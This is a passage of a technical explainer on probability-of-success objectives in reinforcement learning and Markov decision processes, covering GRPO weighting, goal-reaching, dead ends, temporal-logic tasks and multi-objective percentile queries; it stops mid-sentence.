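Developers train language models on a target criterion when they use pass/fail rewards for mathematics and programming. The model writes an answer to a prompt, and a program checks it, giving a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is therefore p, the probability that the answer passes. The model does not need the remaining target as an extra input, because it receives no reward before the end and its input already includes everything it has written so far.

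The training algorithm may still maximise something other than the average of p over all prompts. Three common methods differ in how much weight they give to increases in p.

- **Plain policy gradient** makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward. Its average update follows the gradient of p, written ∇p.
- **Imitating successes** trains the model on the same number of passing answers for each prompt. Its average update is ∇p/p, the gradient of log p.
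- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. For pass/fail rewards the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so with large groups the average update is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. The calculation leaves out the other parts of GRPO, such as the limits it places on each update.

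The table shows the weight each method gives to a small increase in p.

| Current success probability | Plain policy gradient | Imitating successes | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The choice of function does not affect which policy is best on a single prompt, because all three functions increase with p. It matters when a model has to trade success on one prompt against success on another. Suppose the model can either pass two prompts with probability 0.5 each, or pass one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. The second option has the higher average, 0.55, and the higher total of arcsin √p. The first option has the higher total of log p, because 0.5 × 0.5 is greater than 0.9 × 0.2.

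Rare successes are a problem here too. If a model passes a prompt once in 1,000 attempts and GRPO samples 16 answers, all 16 fail about 98% of the time. Every reward then equals the group average, so the group provides no training signal. None of the three functions levels off before p reaches 1, so a model that passes 99% of the time is still trained to pass more often. GRPO weights an improvement at 99% five times as heavily as one at 50%.

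## Maximising the probability of reaching a goal state

In some problems, an agent succeeds if it reaches a goal, regardless of the rewards or penalties it collects on the way. For example, a rover should reach a rock without getting stuck, or an aircraft should reach its destination without a collision. Choosing the policy most likely to reach a set of goal states is called goal-probability maximisation, or MAXPROB.

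Maximising the probability of reaching a target return is a goal-state problem on the augmented state, where the goal is to end the run with a remaining target of at most 0. When the goal is a set of ordinary states, the agent doesn't need to track its return, and a planner can compute the maximum probability of reaching the goal in polynomial time.

### Why the least solution is the right one

Let V(s) be the highest probability of ever reaching the goal from state s. A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach it. V is 1 at the goal and 0 at dead ends, and everywhere else

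V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The planner often doesn't know in advance which states are dead ends, but it can find them by solving the problem. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) does this with a cost of −1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other step. The dead ends are then the states where the lowest expected total cost is 0.

The equation can have false solutions. Suppose an agent in state s can wait, which changes nothing, or go, which leads to the goal with probability 0.6 and to a dead end otherwise. The equation becomes

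V(s) = max{V(s), 0.6},

and every number from 0.6 to 1 satisfies it. A value of 0.9 passes the test because waiting leads to a state whose value is supposedly 0.9, namely s itself. But an agent that waits forever never arrives, so the true value is 0.6, the least solution.

Value iteration can find the least solution by starting with 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then applying the equation repeatedly. After n rounds, V(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal within n steps, so waiting alone does not raise it. Linear programming can also find the least solution, by minimising the values subject to V(s) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every action, with V fixed at 1 at the goal and no value below 0. In the example, the constraints are V(s) ≥ V(s) and V(s) ≥ 0.6, so the smallest value is again 0.6.

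### Interval iteration and end components

Value iteration approaches the maximum probability of reaching the goal from below, but it doesn't bound the remaining error. Suppose that in each step an agent reaches the goal with probability 0.0006, falls into a dead end with probability 0.0004 and otherwise stays where it is. It eventually reaches the goal with probability 0.6. The first round raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0006, so a program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.001 would stop after one round.

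Interval iteration adds an upper bound, as Toyonaga and Nakao did for discounted returns. This bound starts at 1 everywhere except at dead ends, and the program stops when the two bounds are close enough.

| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.9996 |
| 1,000 | 0.379 | 0.747 |
| 5,000 | 0.596 | 0.603 |

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) presents this method as the solution to the imprecision of ordinary value iteration and runs it in PRISM and Storm, two programs for verifying probabilistic systems.

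In the example with "wait" and "go", however, the upper bound stays at 1, because it starts there and max{1, 0.6} is 1. The cause is an end component. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) defines an end component as a strongly connected part of an MDP. It consists of some states and some of their actions, with which the agent can stay inside forever and get from any of the states to any other. State s with the action "wait" is an end component. Two states between which the agent can move back and forth also form one, and each state's incorrect value of 1 then keeps the other's at 1.

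The fix is to collapse end components before starting. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) describes the procedure for maximal end components, which are those not contained in a larger one. If no action leads out of the component and it doesn't contain the goal, the planner merges it with the dead ends. Otherwise, the planner shrinks it to a single state and keeps only the actions that lead out. Suppose an agent can move freely between two rooms, one with an exit that leads to the goal with probability 0.6 and the other with an exit that leads there with probability 0.3. Collapsing the rooms leaves one state with two exits, and the upper bound falls to 0.6 in the first round.

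In theory, both bounds then converge to the true value. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) notes that this guarantee requires exact arithmetic. With the rounded numbers that computers normally use, the bounds may never quite meet.

### An agent that never sets off

An agent can fail even when its planner has the correct values. Here "wait" and "go" are both worth 0.6, so an agent that picks any action with the highest value may wait forever, like the agent that kept postponing its only bet.

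Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) prove in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* that a policy is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty and equalizing, two terms from the theory of gambling. A policy is thrifty if none of its actions lowers the best achievable probability of success. It is equalizing if the expected value of the states where the outcome is still open shrinks to zero as the run goes on. Waiting forever is thrifty but not equalizing, because after a thousand steps the agent has not succeeded and is still in a state where the best achievable probability of success is 0.6.

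With finitely many states, a planner can avoid the problem by working outwards from the goal. It first finds the states where a highest-value action can lead directly to the goal, and selects that action. It then does the same for states where a highest-value action can lead to a state already covered, and so on. From every state with a positive value, the resulting policy has some chance of reaching the goal within a limited number of steps, so it cannot circle forever. The policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

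### Putting a price on failure

Planning researchers often start from the stochastic shortest path problem, in which an agent minimises the expected cost of reaching a goal. This objective makes sense only if some policy is certain to reach the goal. If every policy has some chance of reaching a dead end where costs keep accumulating, all policies have infinite expected cost and cannot be ranked by it.

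*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes two solutions. The first applies when failure has a finite penalty. Suppose someone remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get them there in time. A regular flight with a layover is much cheaper, but they may miss the connection. Missing the concert costs them no more than the price of the ticket, so the regular flight is the sensible choice.

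In this case the agent incurs a penalty D for failing. If the penalty applies only in dead ends, a state from which the agent can still reach the goal may have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose D is 100 and a state has a single action, which costs 1.01 and reaches the goal with probability 0.01, but otherwise leads to a dead end. The state's expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, compared with 100 for a dead end. However large D is, some problem contains such a state. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state at a cost of D, which caps the expected cost of every state at D. Treating "give up" as an ordinary action that ends the run turns the problem back into a stochastic shortest path problem, so the usual algorithms apply.

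The choice of D determines how much risk the agent accepts. In one of their examples, a risky action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while a safe action costs 3 and always reaches it. With D = 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the agent is indifferent between the two, although the safe action succeeds twice as often. The agent prefers the risky action if D is lower and the safe one if D is higher.

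### Probability first, cost second

The other proposal applies when no saving in cost could justify a failure. Kolobov and colleagues' example is an ascent of Mount Everest, where a dead end is a fatal accident. The planner finds the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal and, among these, chooses the one with the lowest expected cost over successful runs.

The calculation has two stages. First, the planner computes V and discards every action that doesn't attain the maximum. Then it minimises expected cost with the remaining actions, after replacing each transition probability by the probability given that the run succeeds:

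p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) / V(s).

For example, if an action leads with equal probability to states with values 0.8 and 0.4, then V(s) is 0.6 and the new probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, because runs that succeed are more likely to have passed through the better state. If waiting has a cost, the second stage also settles the choice between "wait" and "go" in favour of "go", because waiting forever has infinite total cost.

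The criterion counts only the cost of successful runs. Two policies that succeed equally often and at the same cost are therefore ranked equally, even if one has much higher costs when it fails.

The order of the two stages matters. Baier and colleagues study an agent that optimises its result over successful runs without first maximising the probability of success. In their example, half the runs reach the goal with a reward that can be set to any whole number, such as 10. In the other half, the agent reaches a state where it can either go to the goal for no reward or gamble. Each gamble gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state with probability 0.5, and otherwise the run fails.

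If the agent always goes to the goal, every run succeeds and the average reward is 5. If it gambles until it fails, only half of the runs succeed, but their average reward is 10. The agent improves its average by failing in the runs that would have lowered it. It can raise the average slightly more by going to the goal if it survives twelve gambles, which requires counting them. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an average can exceed a given level is PSPACE-hard. Putting probability first excludes all these policies except the one that always goes to the goal.

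A large enough finite penalty D gives the same policy as putting probability first. Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem has a threshold for D above which the two methods agree, but they know of no principled way to find it in advance. On 21 benchmark problems they guessed D = 500, which gave the right policy every time and was at least ten times faster than the two-stage method. The difference was largest when the goal was reachable with certainty. In that case, the two-stage search's initial assumption of a value of 1 everywhere is correct, but the search still has to examine all the actions that look optimal in case they form a trap. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) later narrowed the gap and reports speed-ups of up to a factor of ten over the previous state of the art.

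### Is one percentage point worth 999?

Suppose plan A reaches the goal with probability 0.99 at a cost of 1,000, and plan B reaches it with probability 0.98 at a cost of 1. The agent incurs the cost at the start, whether or not it succeeds.

An agent that puts probability first chooses A, and would still choose it if A cost a million and succeeded only 0.0001 percentage points more often than B. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, prove that such an agent can accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability, and argue that its preferences may not represent what real decision makers want.

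With a finite penalty D, A has an expected cost of 1,000 + 0.01D and B of 1 + 0.02D, so A is better only if D is above 99,900. A costs 999 more per attempt and prevents one failure per hundred attempts, which comes to 99,900 per failure avoided. If the unit is a euro, paying that much to avoid missing a concert is absurd, but many people would consider it cheap for preventing a death. Putting probability first means choosing A in both cases.

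Another problem with the Everest example is that a climber who turns back alive also fails to reach the summit. If the summit is the only goal, the criterion ranks turning back no higher than dying. It produces the intended advice only if the goal is to come home safely, whether or not the climber reaches the top, but the best policy for that goal is to stay at home.

Freire and Delgado propose a compromise based on expected utility. A run with total cost C gets utility u(C), which falls as C rises but stays within a fixed range R, plus a bonus K if it reaches the goal. If K is greater than R, the agent prefers any run that reaches the goal to any run that doesn't, whatever they cost. It can still accept a lower probability of success to save money. They show that a plan with success probability P′ can beat one with a higher probability P only if

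P′/P > K/(R + K).

With R = 1, the right-hand side equals 0.98/0.99 when K is 98, so the agent will always choose A if K is at least 98, however high A's cost. With a smaller K, it may choose B. Freire and Delgado's experiments use u(C) = exp(−0.1C). With this function, and if failed runs get the lowest utility, 0, the agent switches from B to A when K is about 89.

This guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the costs, whereas the penalty needed for the same result grows with them. But even when the bonus ranks every success above every failure, the best-scoring plan can have a large risk of failure. With K = R, a plan with a 51% chance of success can beat one that is certain to succeed, if its cost is low enough and the certain plan's cost is high enough.

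In practice the risks can be much smaller. Freire and Delgado tested the method on a swimmer who can cross a river above a waterfall or walk to a bridge. The bridge is safe and costs 201. With K = R = 1, the chosen policy succeeded more than 96% of the time at all three strengths of current, and used the bridge only when the current was strongest.

With the strongest current, their method had a lower probability of success than a finite penalty did at the same average cost. They attribute this to risk aversion in the utility function, but exp(−0.1C) favours risk in costs. It gives an even chance of a cost of 0 or 20 a utility of 0.57, compared with 0.37 for a certain cost of 10. The gap did shrink when they replaced 0.1 with smaller numbers, which make the function closer to linear.

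The method also makes planning harder. Because u is nonlinear, the best action can depend on the cost accumulated so far, so the state has to include that cost. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* treats this dependence as a drawback of the criterion.

### Tasks with several stages

A goal can also be a condition on the whole run. Suppose a robot must collect a parcel in room A, deliver it to room B and never enter the stairwell C. Temporal logic expresses such tasks as formulas. With F for "at some time from now on", G for "always from now on" and ¬ for "not", the task is

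F(A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬C.

The robot starts in a hall. From there it can always get to A, but on the way to B it falls into C with probability 0.1. From A it can only return to the hall. In B it can stay or go back to the hall, and both are safe.

The planner first translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks the robot's progress from the rooms it visits. Here the automaton has four states: waiting for A, waiting for B, done, and failed. It moves from "waiting for A" to "waiting for B" when the robot enters A, and from there to "done" when the robot enters B. Entering C moves it from any state, including "done", to "failed", where it stays.

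Next, the planner forms the product of the automaton and the MDP. Each state of the product is a pair, such as (hall, waiting for B), and each action updates both parts. The pair plays the same role as the augmented state in earlier problems, but it records a stage of the task instead of a remaining target.

The planner then looks for end components in the product. In a finite MDP, an endless run eventually settles in some end component with probability 1. An end component is accepting if an agent that keeps moving around it satisfies the formula. Staying in B after delivery and moving between the hall and A after delivery are both accepting. Moving between the hall and A while still waiting for B is also an end component, but it is not accepting because the robot never delivers the parcel.

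Finally, the planner treats every state in an accepting component as a goal and maximises the probability of reaching one. The table gives the best action for each pair, with the probability of success in brackets.

| Room | Waiting for A | Waiting for B | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | go to A (0.9) | go to B (0.9) | go to A (1) |
| A | – | return to hall (0.9) | return to hall (1) |
| B | return to hall (0.9) | – | stay (1) |

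The best action in the hall depends on the stage. If the robot ignores the stage, it never delivers the parcel if it always goes to A, and never collects it if it always goes to B. Choosing at random can help. If the robot goes from the hall to A with probability q and otherwise to B, where it stays, it succeeds with probability 0.9q for any q below 1. This probability approaches 0.9 as q approaches 1, but it is 0 at q = 1.

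The same method works for tasks that never end, such as visiting rooms A and B again and again. An accepting component must then contain both rooms. The main difficulty is the size of the automaton, which in the worst case grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

### Learning such tasks

A robot that doesn't know the transition probabilities can still run the automaton, since it knows the formula. It can then apply Q-learning to pairs of room and stage. Deciding when to give the reward is hard, because the robot can't confirm from a finite run that it will never enter C. If the task were only to visit A and then B, the robot could receive a reward of 1 when it reaches B.

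One solution is to end the run as a success with a small probability ε at every step in the stage "done". A robot that stays in B is then certain to be rewarded eventually. A robot that keeps leaving B and coming back through the hall will eventually fall into C, so its true probability of success is 0. But if the run ends before it falls, it is rewarded by mistake. After a delivery, the robot that keeps leaving B has a 97% chance of a reward if ε is 0.5 and a 17% chance if ε is 0.01. With a small enough ε, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest true probability of success. However, a small ε delays rewards, which arrive after 100 steps on average if ε is 0.01.

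How small ε must be depends on unknown probabilities, and no fixed amount of experience is sure to reveal them. Suppose B has two parking places, one safe and one where the robot rolls into C with probability one in a billion per step. Staying forever succeeds with probability 1 in the safe place and 0 in the other. If the robot tries each place for a million steps, there is a 99.9% chance that it never rolls into C, and the data then don't show which place is safe. More data doesn't remove the problem, because the unknown probability could be smaller still. No learning algorithm can therefore guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of steps fixed in advance for all such problems.

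Reaching an ordinary goal without a deadline poses the same difficulty. If "wait" had a one-in-a-billion chance per step of leading to the goal, waiting forever would succeed with probability 1 and beat "go", which succeeds with probability 0.6. A deadline removes the difficulty, because an event that rare hardly ever happens within 1,000 steps. Knowing a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability also helps, since the robot can then work out how long to watch. The problem doesn't arise with discounted rewards, because the distant future has almost no effect on the return.

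### Reaching a target and avoiding danger in continuous spaces

Aircraft positions and portfolio values vary continuously, so a planner cannot list all the states. Chatterjee and colleagues study how to reach a target set in such a space before leaving a larger safe set. The equation for V is the same, except that an integral over next states replaces the sum. V is 1 in the target and 0 outside the safe set.

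They prove that V is again the smallest solution and that some deterministic policy based only on the current state is optimal. The proof assumes that the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and the action, and that under every policy the process eventually enters the target or leaves the safe set. The second assumption excludes options like "wait" and makes every policy equalizing, so any thrifty policy is optimal.

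In one example, the state is a number x. At each step, x changes by an amount the controller chooses between −1 and 1, plus standard normal noise. The target is the interval from −1 to 1, and the safe set is the interval from −3 to 3. To maximise the chance of hitting the target in the next step, the controller should always push x towards 0 by the maximum amount. From x = 2, it hits the target with probability 0.48 and leaves the safe set with probability 0.02. Otherwise, it can try again. Because of the noise, x eventually hits the target or leaves the safe set with probability 1.

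Chatterjee and colleagues also show how easily a reward can encode the wrong problem. A reward of 1 for entering the target, −1 for leaving the safe set and 0 at every other step leads to the highest probability of success. Adding 1 to every reward changes the best behaviour because the number of steps isn't fixed. The agent would then get 2 for entering the target, 0 for leaving the safe set and 1 for every other step, so it would do best to avoid both outcomes for as long as possible. A penalty for each step can cause the opposite problem. If the agent gets −1 for each step before either outcome and only 1 for reaching the target, it tries to finish quickly, even by leaving the safe set.

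Discounting the reward for reaching the target also changes the problem. Discounting an expected reward is equivalent to stopping at random, so the agent maximises the probability of reaching the target before a random deadline. At γ = 0.99, it would prefer a 60% chance of arriving in one step to a 90% chance of arriving in 50 steps, because 0.99 × 0.6 ≈ 0.59 is greater than 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.9 ≈ 0.54.

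Ávila and Junca (2018), in *On reachability of Markov chains*, do without the assumption that every run is eventually decided, provided the states and actions are countable. They change the process so that a run stays in the target or the unsafe set once it has entered. Then, like Filar and colleagues, they turn the probability of success into a long-run average by giving a reward of 1 for every step in the target. Waiting forever has an average of 0 and "go" has an average of 0.6, so the false values above 0.6 never appear. They also consider runs that continue after entering the unsafe set, with a limit on the probability of entering it. The agent must then remember whether it has already entered that set.

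## Several probability guarantees at once

A controller often has to meet several requirements with one policy, such as arriving on time and saving fuel. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, study whether a single policy can satisfy

P(G₁ ≥ τ₁) ≥ α₁, P(G₂ ≥ τ₂) ≥ α₂, …, P(G_q ≥ τ_q) ≥ α_q.

This is a percentile query with q requirements, each with its own target and probability. The requirements can concern different quantities, such as time and fuel written as negative rewards, or the same quantity. In one example, a traveller wants her trip to stay within one time limit in at least 50% of runs and within a longer limit in 95%. In another, she wants to arrive within a time limit in 95% of runs and keep fuel consumption below a limit in half of them.

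### Separate and joint guarantees

The query bounds the probability of meeting each requirement separately and doesn't specify how often they must be met together. Suppose the driver going to the airport wants at least half of her trips to take no more than 48 minutes and at least half to cost no more than €5. The motorway is cheap and usually fast enough, the toll road is fast enough but too expensive, and the back roads are cheap but too slow.

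| Policy | Within 48 minutes | At most €5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the motorway | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Toll road or back roads, by the toss of a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Both policies satisfy the query, but with the coin no trip is ever both fast and cheap.

Requirement i fails with probability at most 1 − αᵢ, so the chance that at least one requirement fails is at most the sum of these numbers. All of them therefore hold together with probability at least

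1 − [(1 − α₁) + … + (1 − α_q)],

if this is positive. Two requirements at 0.5 guarantee nothing jointly, and two at 0.6 guarantee 0.2. Ten requirements at 0.95 guarantee only 0.5. To secure a joint probability of 0.9 in this way, each of ten requirements must hold with probability 0.99.

A planner can also bound the joint probability, which is the probability that a single run meets every target. The planner then again has only one probability to maximise and does not need to randomise. Haase and Kiefer's problems with several inequalities on the total cost are of this kind. Randour and colleagues note that separate bounds may allow more flexibility in modelling. Separate bounds suit a bus company that has promised its passengers punctuality and its owners low fuel bills, since keeping either promise has some value even if the other is broken. A joint bound suits the driver if either arriving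 late or running out of money would ruin her trip.

### Why a coin can be necessary

If the motorway is closed, the driver cannot satisfy her query without tossing a coin. Randour and colleagues use an example of the same form to prove that such queries can require randomisation. An agent chooses once between actions a and b, each of which leads to a state the agent never leaves. Action a gives payoffs of 1 on the first quantity and 0 on the second, and b gives 0 and 1. The query requires, for each quantity, a payoff of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

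If the agent chooses a with probability q, it meets the first requirement with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. Both probabilities are at least 1/2 only if q is exactly 1/2. A deterministic policy has q = 0 or q = 1, so it cannot achieve this. Giving it more memory would not help, because nothing happens before the choice.

Choosing at random among policies never gives a higher probability of reaching a single target than the best of those policies does. When there are two targets, each policy has a pair of probabilities, one for each target. Choosing with equal probability between a policy with the pair (1, 0) and one with (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), and neither of the two policies alone reaches each target with probability at least 0.5.

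The driver's plan satisfies the query only until the coin lands. After that, one requirement is certain to hold and the other is certain to fail. Over 1,000 trips, she can expect about 500 fast ones and 500 cheap ones, but each trip is only one or the other. She has to accept the result of each toss rather than toss again whenever she dislikes it.

### Turning the query into a linear program

When costs are never negative and every run ends at a single destination, Randour and colleagues solve the problem in three steps.

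1. Add the total of each cost to the state, counting only until it exceeds the largest limit.
2. For each requirement, collect the states at the destination whose total is within the limit. The requirement then becomes a demand to reach this set Rᵢ with probability at least αᵢ.
3. Use a linear program to find one policy that meets all these demands.

If the original problem has |S| states, d kinds of cost and a largest limit of L, the new problem has at most about |S|(L + 2)^d states. With 100 original states and a limit of 60, this is 6,200 states for one kind of cost, 384,400 for two and about 24 million for three.

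The linear program for a single goal used one value per state, the best chance of success from there. With several goals, a state has no single best value, because raising one probability can lower another. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, reduce the problem to a different linear program. Its variables y(s, a) give the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. They must balance in every state before the destination:

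Σₐ y(s, a) = 1[s is the start] + Σ p(s | s′, a′) y(s′, a′),

where the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The left side counts departures from s and the right side counts arrivals. The program also requires the expected number of arrivals in each Rᵢ to be at least αᵢ. Since a run arrives at the destination only once, this number is a probability. The policy then chooses a in s with probability y(s, a) divided by the total for s.

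The two-step example, with its safe action a and risky action b, shows how this works. Replacing each reward r by a cost of 1 − r makes every cost non-negative. Because every run has two steps, G ≥ −1 means a total cost of at most 3, and G ≥ 0 means at most 2.

Suppose the query requires P(G ≥ −1) ≥ 0.85 and P(G ≥ 0) ≥ 0.6. None of the four deterministic policies satisfies both. Always choosing *a* reaches 0 too rarely, and choosing *a* after a gain and *b* after a loss reaches −1 too rarely.

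After a gain, a secures both targets. The only variable left is y, the probability that a run begins with a loss and continues with b. The requirements become

1 − y/2 ≥ 0.85 and 0.5 + y/2 ≥ 0.6,

so y must lie between 0.2 and 0.3. A loss occurs half the time, so the agent should choose b after a loss with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. With a fair coin, it reaches −1 with probability 0.875 and 0 with probability 0.625. It needs the coin even though both requirements concern the same return, but only after a loss.

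The problem is harder when requirements have different destinations, because the agent must remember which ones it has visited. Randour and colleagues give an example with k pairs of rooms. The agent first passes through a random room in each pair, then returns to each pair and must choose the room it missed. It has to remember which of 2ᵏ possible combinations occurred, or about a million for 20 pairs. They prove that deciding whether a policy can visit all of several target sets with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete, whereas the same question for one set is easy.

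### Results for other payoffs

Randour and colleagues distinguish the size of the model from the size of the query, because a typical application has a large model and only a few requirements. The table summarises their main results for queries about several quantities.

| Payoff | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Highest or lowest reward in the run | polynomial in the model, exponential in the query |
| Long-run average, judged by the level it keeps returning to | polynomial |
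| Long-run average, judged by the level it eventually stays above | polynomial in the model, exponential in the query |
| Total of non-negative costs | polynomial in the model, exponential in the query |
| Total of gains and losses | undecidable with four quantities |
| Discounted total | relaxed version solvable in exponential time |

The two kinds of **long-run average** differ when the average never settles. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for account A in one room and 1 per step for account B in another, and moving between them takes an unpaid step. The agent can make each stay longer than all earlier stays combined, by an ever larger factor. At the end of each long stay in A's room, A's average is close to 1 and B's is close to 0, and the next stay reverses this. Both averages keep returning close to 1, so they satisfy a target of 1 under the more lenient definition, although they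 are never high at the same time. Under the stricter definition, the agent can secure 0.5 for each account. Even this requires unlimited memory, because an agent that moves at regular intervals loses a fixed share of its steps to moving.

The proof of undecidability for totals with gains and losses uses two-counter machines, which are simple programs that can raise or lower two counters by 1 and test whether a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts. Randour and colleagues build an MDP in which the agent simulates the program and records the counters c₁ and c₂ as four totals, c₁, −c₁, c₂ and −c₂. The query requires all four totals to be at most 0 at the end, each with probability 1.

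At every step, the simulation may stop at random. The agent can then usually lower all the totals and succeed. But if it has just treated a counter as zero, the run may continue to a check where the agent can lower every total except that counter's, so the run fails if the counter was above zero. The probability of success is therefore less than 1 if the agent makes a single mistake or the program halts. The agent can satisfy the query exactly when the program runs forever, so an algorithm for these queries would solve the halting problem.

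For discounted totals, an exact answer would settle whether, for a given number t and discount factor, some infinite sequence of zeros and ones has a discounted sum of exactly t. This problem was open when Randour and colleagues wrote. Suppose one action adds 0 to each of two totals, before discounting, and another adds 1 to the first and −1 to the second. Requiring with certainty that the first total is at least t and the second at least −t forces the first to equal t.

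The relaxed version allows an error of ε. The planner ignores all rewards after a certain step and rounds the totals, so that each simplification changes a total by at most ε/2. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and ε is 0.1, the planner needs to look about 50 steps ahead when the discount factor is 0.9, and about 750 when it is 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.9, each total has about 9,000 possible rounded values, so two requirements give about 81 million combinations.

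The planner then solves the query twice, first with every target raised by ε and then with every target lowered by ε. If it finds a policy for the raised targets, the answer is "yes". If it finds none even for the lowered targets, the answer is "no". Otherwise the answer is "unknown", in which case some policy meets the targets lowered by 2ε and none meets the targets raised by 2ε. A smaller ε narrows the range of targets that can give "unknown" but cannot eliminate it.

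### Guarantees that hold on every run

A requirement that holds with probability 1 can still fail on a possible run. Someone who tosses a coin until it shows heads will stop with probability 1, but an endless series of tails is possible. A sure requirement must hold on every possible run, including those with probability 0. Whether it can be met depends only on which outcomes are possible, so a planner can treat random outcomes as if an opponent chose them.

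*Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) combines one requirement that must hold on every possible run with another that needs to hold only with a given probability. Both are parity conditions. A parity condition gives each state a number, and an endless run satisfies it if the highest number that keeps recurring is even.

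In their example, the agent must keep visiting state c or state d on every run, and with probability 1 it must visit d only finitely often. Each attempt to reach c succeeds half the time, while d is always available. The agent can proceed in rounds, trying to reach c up to i + 1 times in round i and going to d once if every attempt fails. Every round then includes a visit to c or d, and the expected number of visits to d over the endless run is 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2. If the agent always stopped after ten attempts, it would visit d about once every 1,000 rounds forever. It therefore needs unlimited memory to keep raising the number of attempts.

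*Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (Berthon, Katoen and Winkler, 2024) combines a sure requirement with several probabilities of reaching final states. In its example, a game show contestant chooses one of two pairs of dice and can win a bike, a surfboard or both. Half the faces of each red die mean "roll again", and she may then switch to the green die, which always ends the game.

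| Strategy | Chance of the bike | Chance of the board |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, red die until it shows a prize | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pair 2, red die until it shows a prize | 1/3 | 1 |
| Pair 2, green die | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Tossing a coin to choose between the first two strategies would also give a probability of 2/3 for each prize. The green die in pair 2 makes the coin unnecessary, which shows that randomness in the environment can sometimes replace randomness in the policy.

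Because the show is live, the contestant must also set in advance a limit on how many times she may roll a red die. With pair 1 and a limit of ten red rolls, after which the green die gives her the board, she wins the bike with probability 0.999 and the board with probability 0.334. She cannot reach exactly 1 and 1/3 with any limit, but she can get as close as she likes by raising it. The answer to a query can therefore depend on whether it uses "more than" or "at least". Berthon and colleagues show that queries with only "more than" are in NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems where both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. For "at least", their algorithm takes exponential time because it must also determine which points on the edge of the possible range are attainable.

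Sproston (2026), in *Probabilistic Timed Automata with Multiple Sure and Threshold Objectives*, extends such results to systems with continuous clocks. The method groups clock readings into finitely many regions, which produces an ordinary MDP that can be exponentially larger than the original description. Clocks also introduce unrealistic strategies. In Sproston's example, an agent can reach a location with probability 1 by retrying indefinitely, but all the attempts must fit into one unit of time. A sure requirement that time keeps advancing rules out this strategy, because every attempt could fail and time would then never advance beyond that unit.

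A policy may also have to meet guarantees under several models of the world. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) describes a controller that must perform well under normal conditions, a minor failure and a major failure, with no advance information about which applies.

### How much randomness is enough

An agent can randomise by tossing a coin at each step, or by drawing one deterministic policy at the start and following it throughout. Reproducing a fresh toss at every step of an endless run would require drawing from uncountably many deterministic policies. Main and Randour (2025) prove in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* that far fewer are enough if only the expected payoffs matter. If d payoffs have finite expectations under every policy, an agent can obtain any achievable combination of expectations by drawing from at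 most d + 1 deterministic policies.

This covers percentile queries, because every success probability is the expectation of a payoff that is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Three requirements therefore need at most four policies. In the two-step example, the agent can toss its fair coin before the run to decide whether to always choose a or to choose a after a gain and b after a loss.

Main and Randour give the example of a commuter who can cycle or wait for a train during a strike. She wants to arrive on time with probability above 90% and to keep her average journey time below 27 units. No deterministic policy achieves both, but a suitable mixture of two does. On some days she keeps trying to take the train, and on others she gives up after two attempts and cycles.

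*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs (Technical Report)* (2019) shows that finding optimal policies for several objectives is NP-hard if the policies must be deterministic, whereas the linear program for reaching several final states can be solved in polynomial time if the agent may randomise.

### Software and trade-off curves

According to Sproston, the verification programs PRISM, Storm and mcsta implement methods for multi-objective queries, which researchers have applied to autonomous driving and to task planning for mobile robots. In *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012) distinguish three questions: whether a combination of requirements is achievable, how far one quantity can be improved while the other requirements hold, and what the whole trade-off curve looks like. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) reports that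 Storm supports properties with several cost limits, which a query about both time and fuel requires.

Storm can solve a linear program or apply ordinary single-objective methods repeatedly. One way to do the latter is to give each probability a weight and maximise the weighted sum. In the two-step example, the planner would maximise

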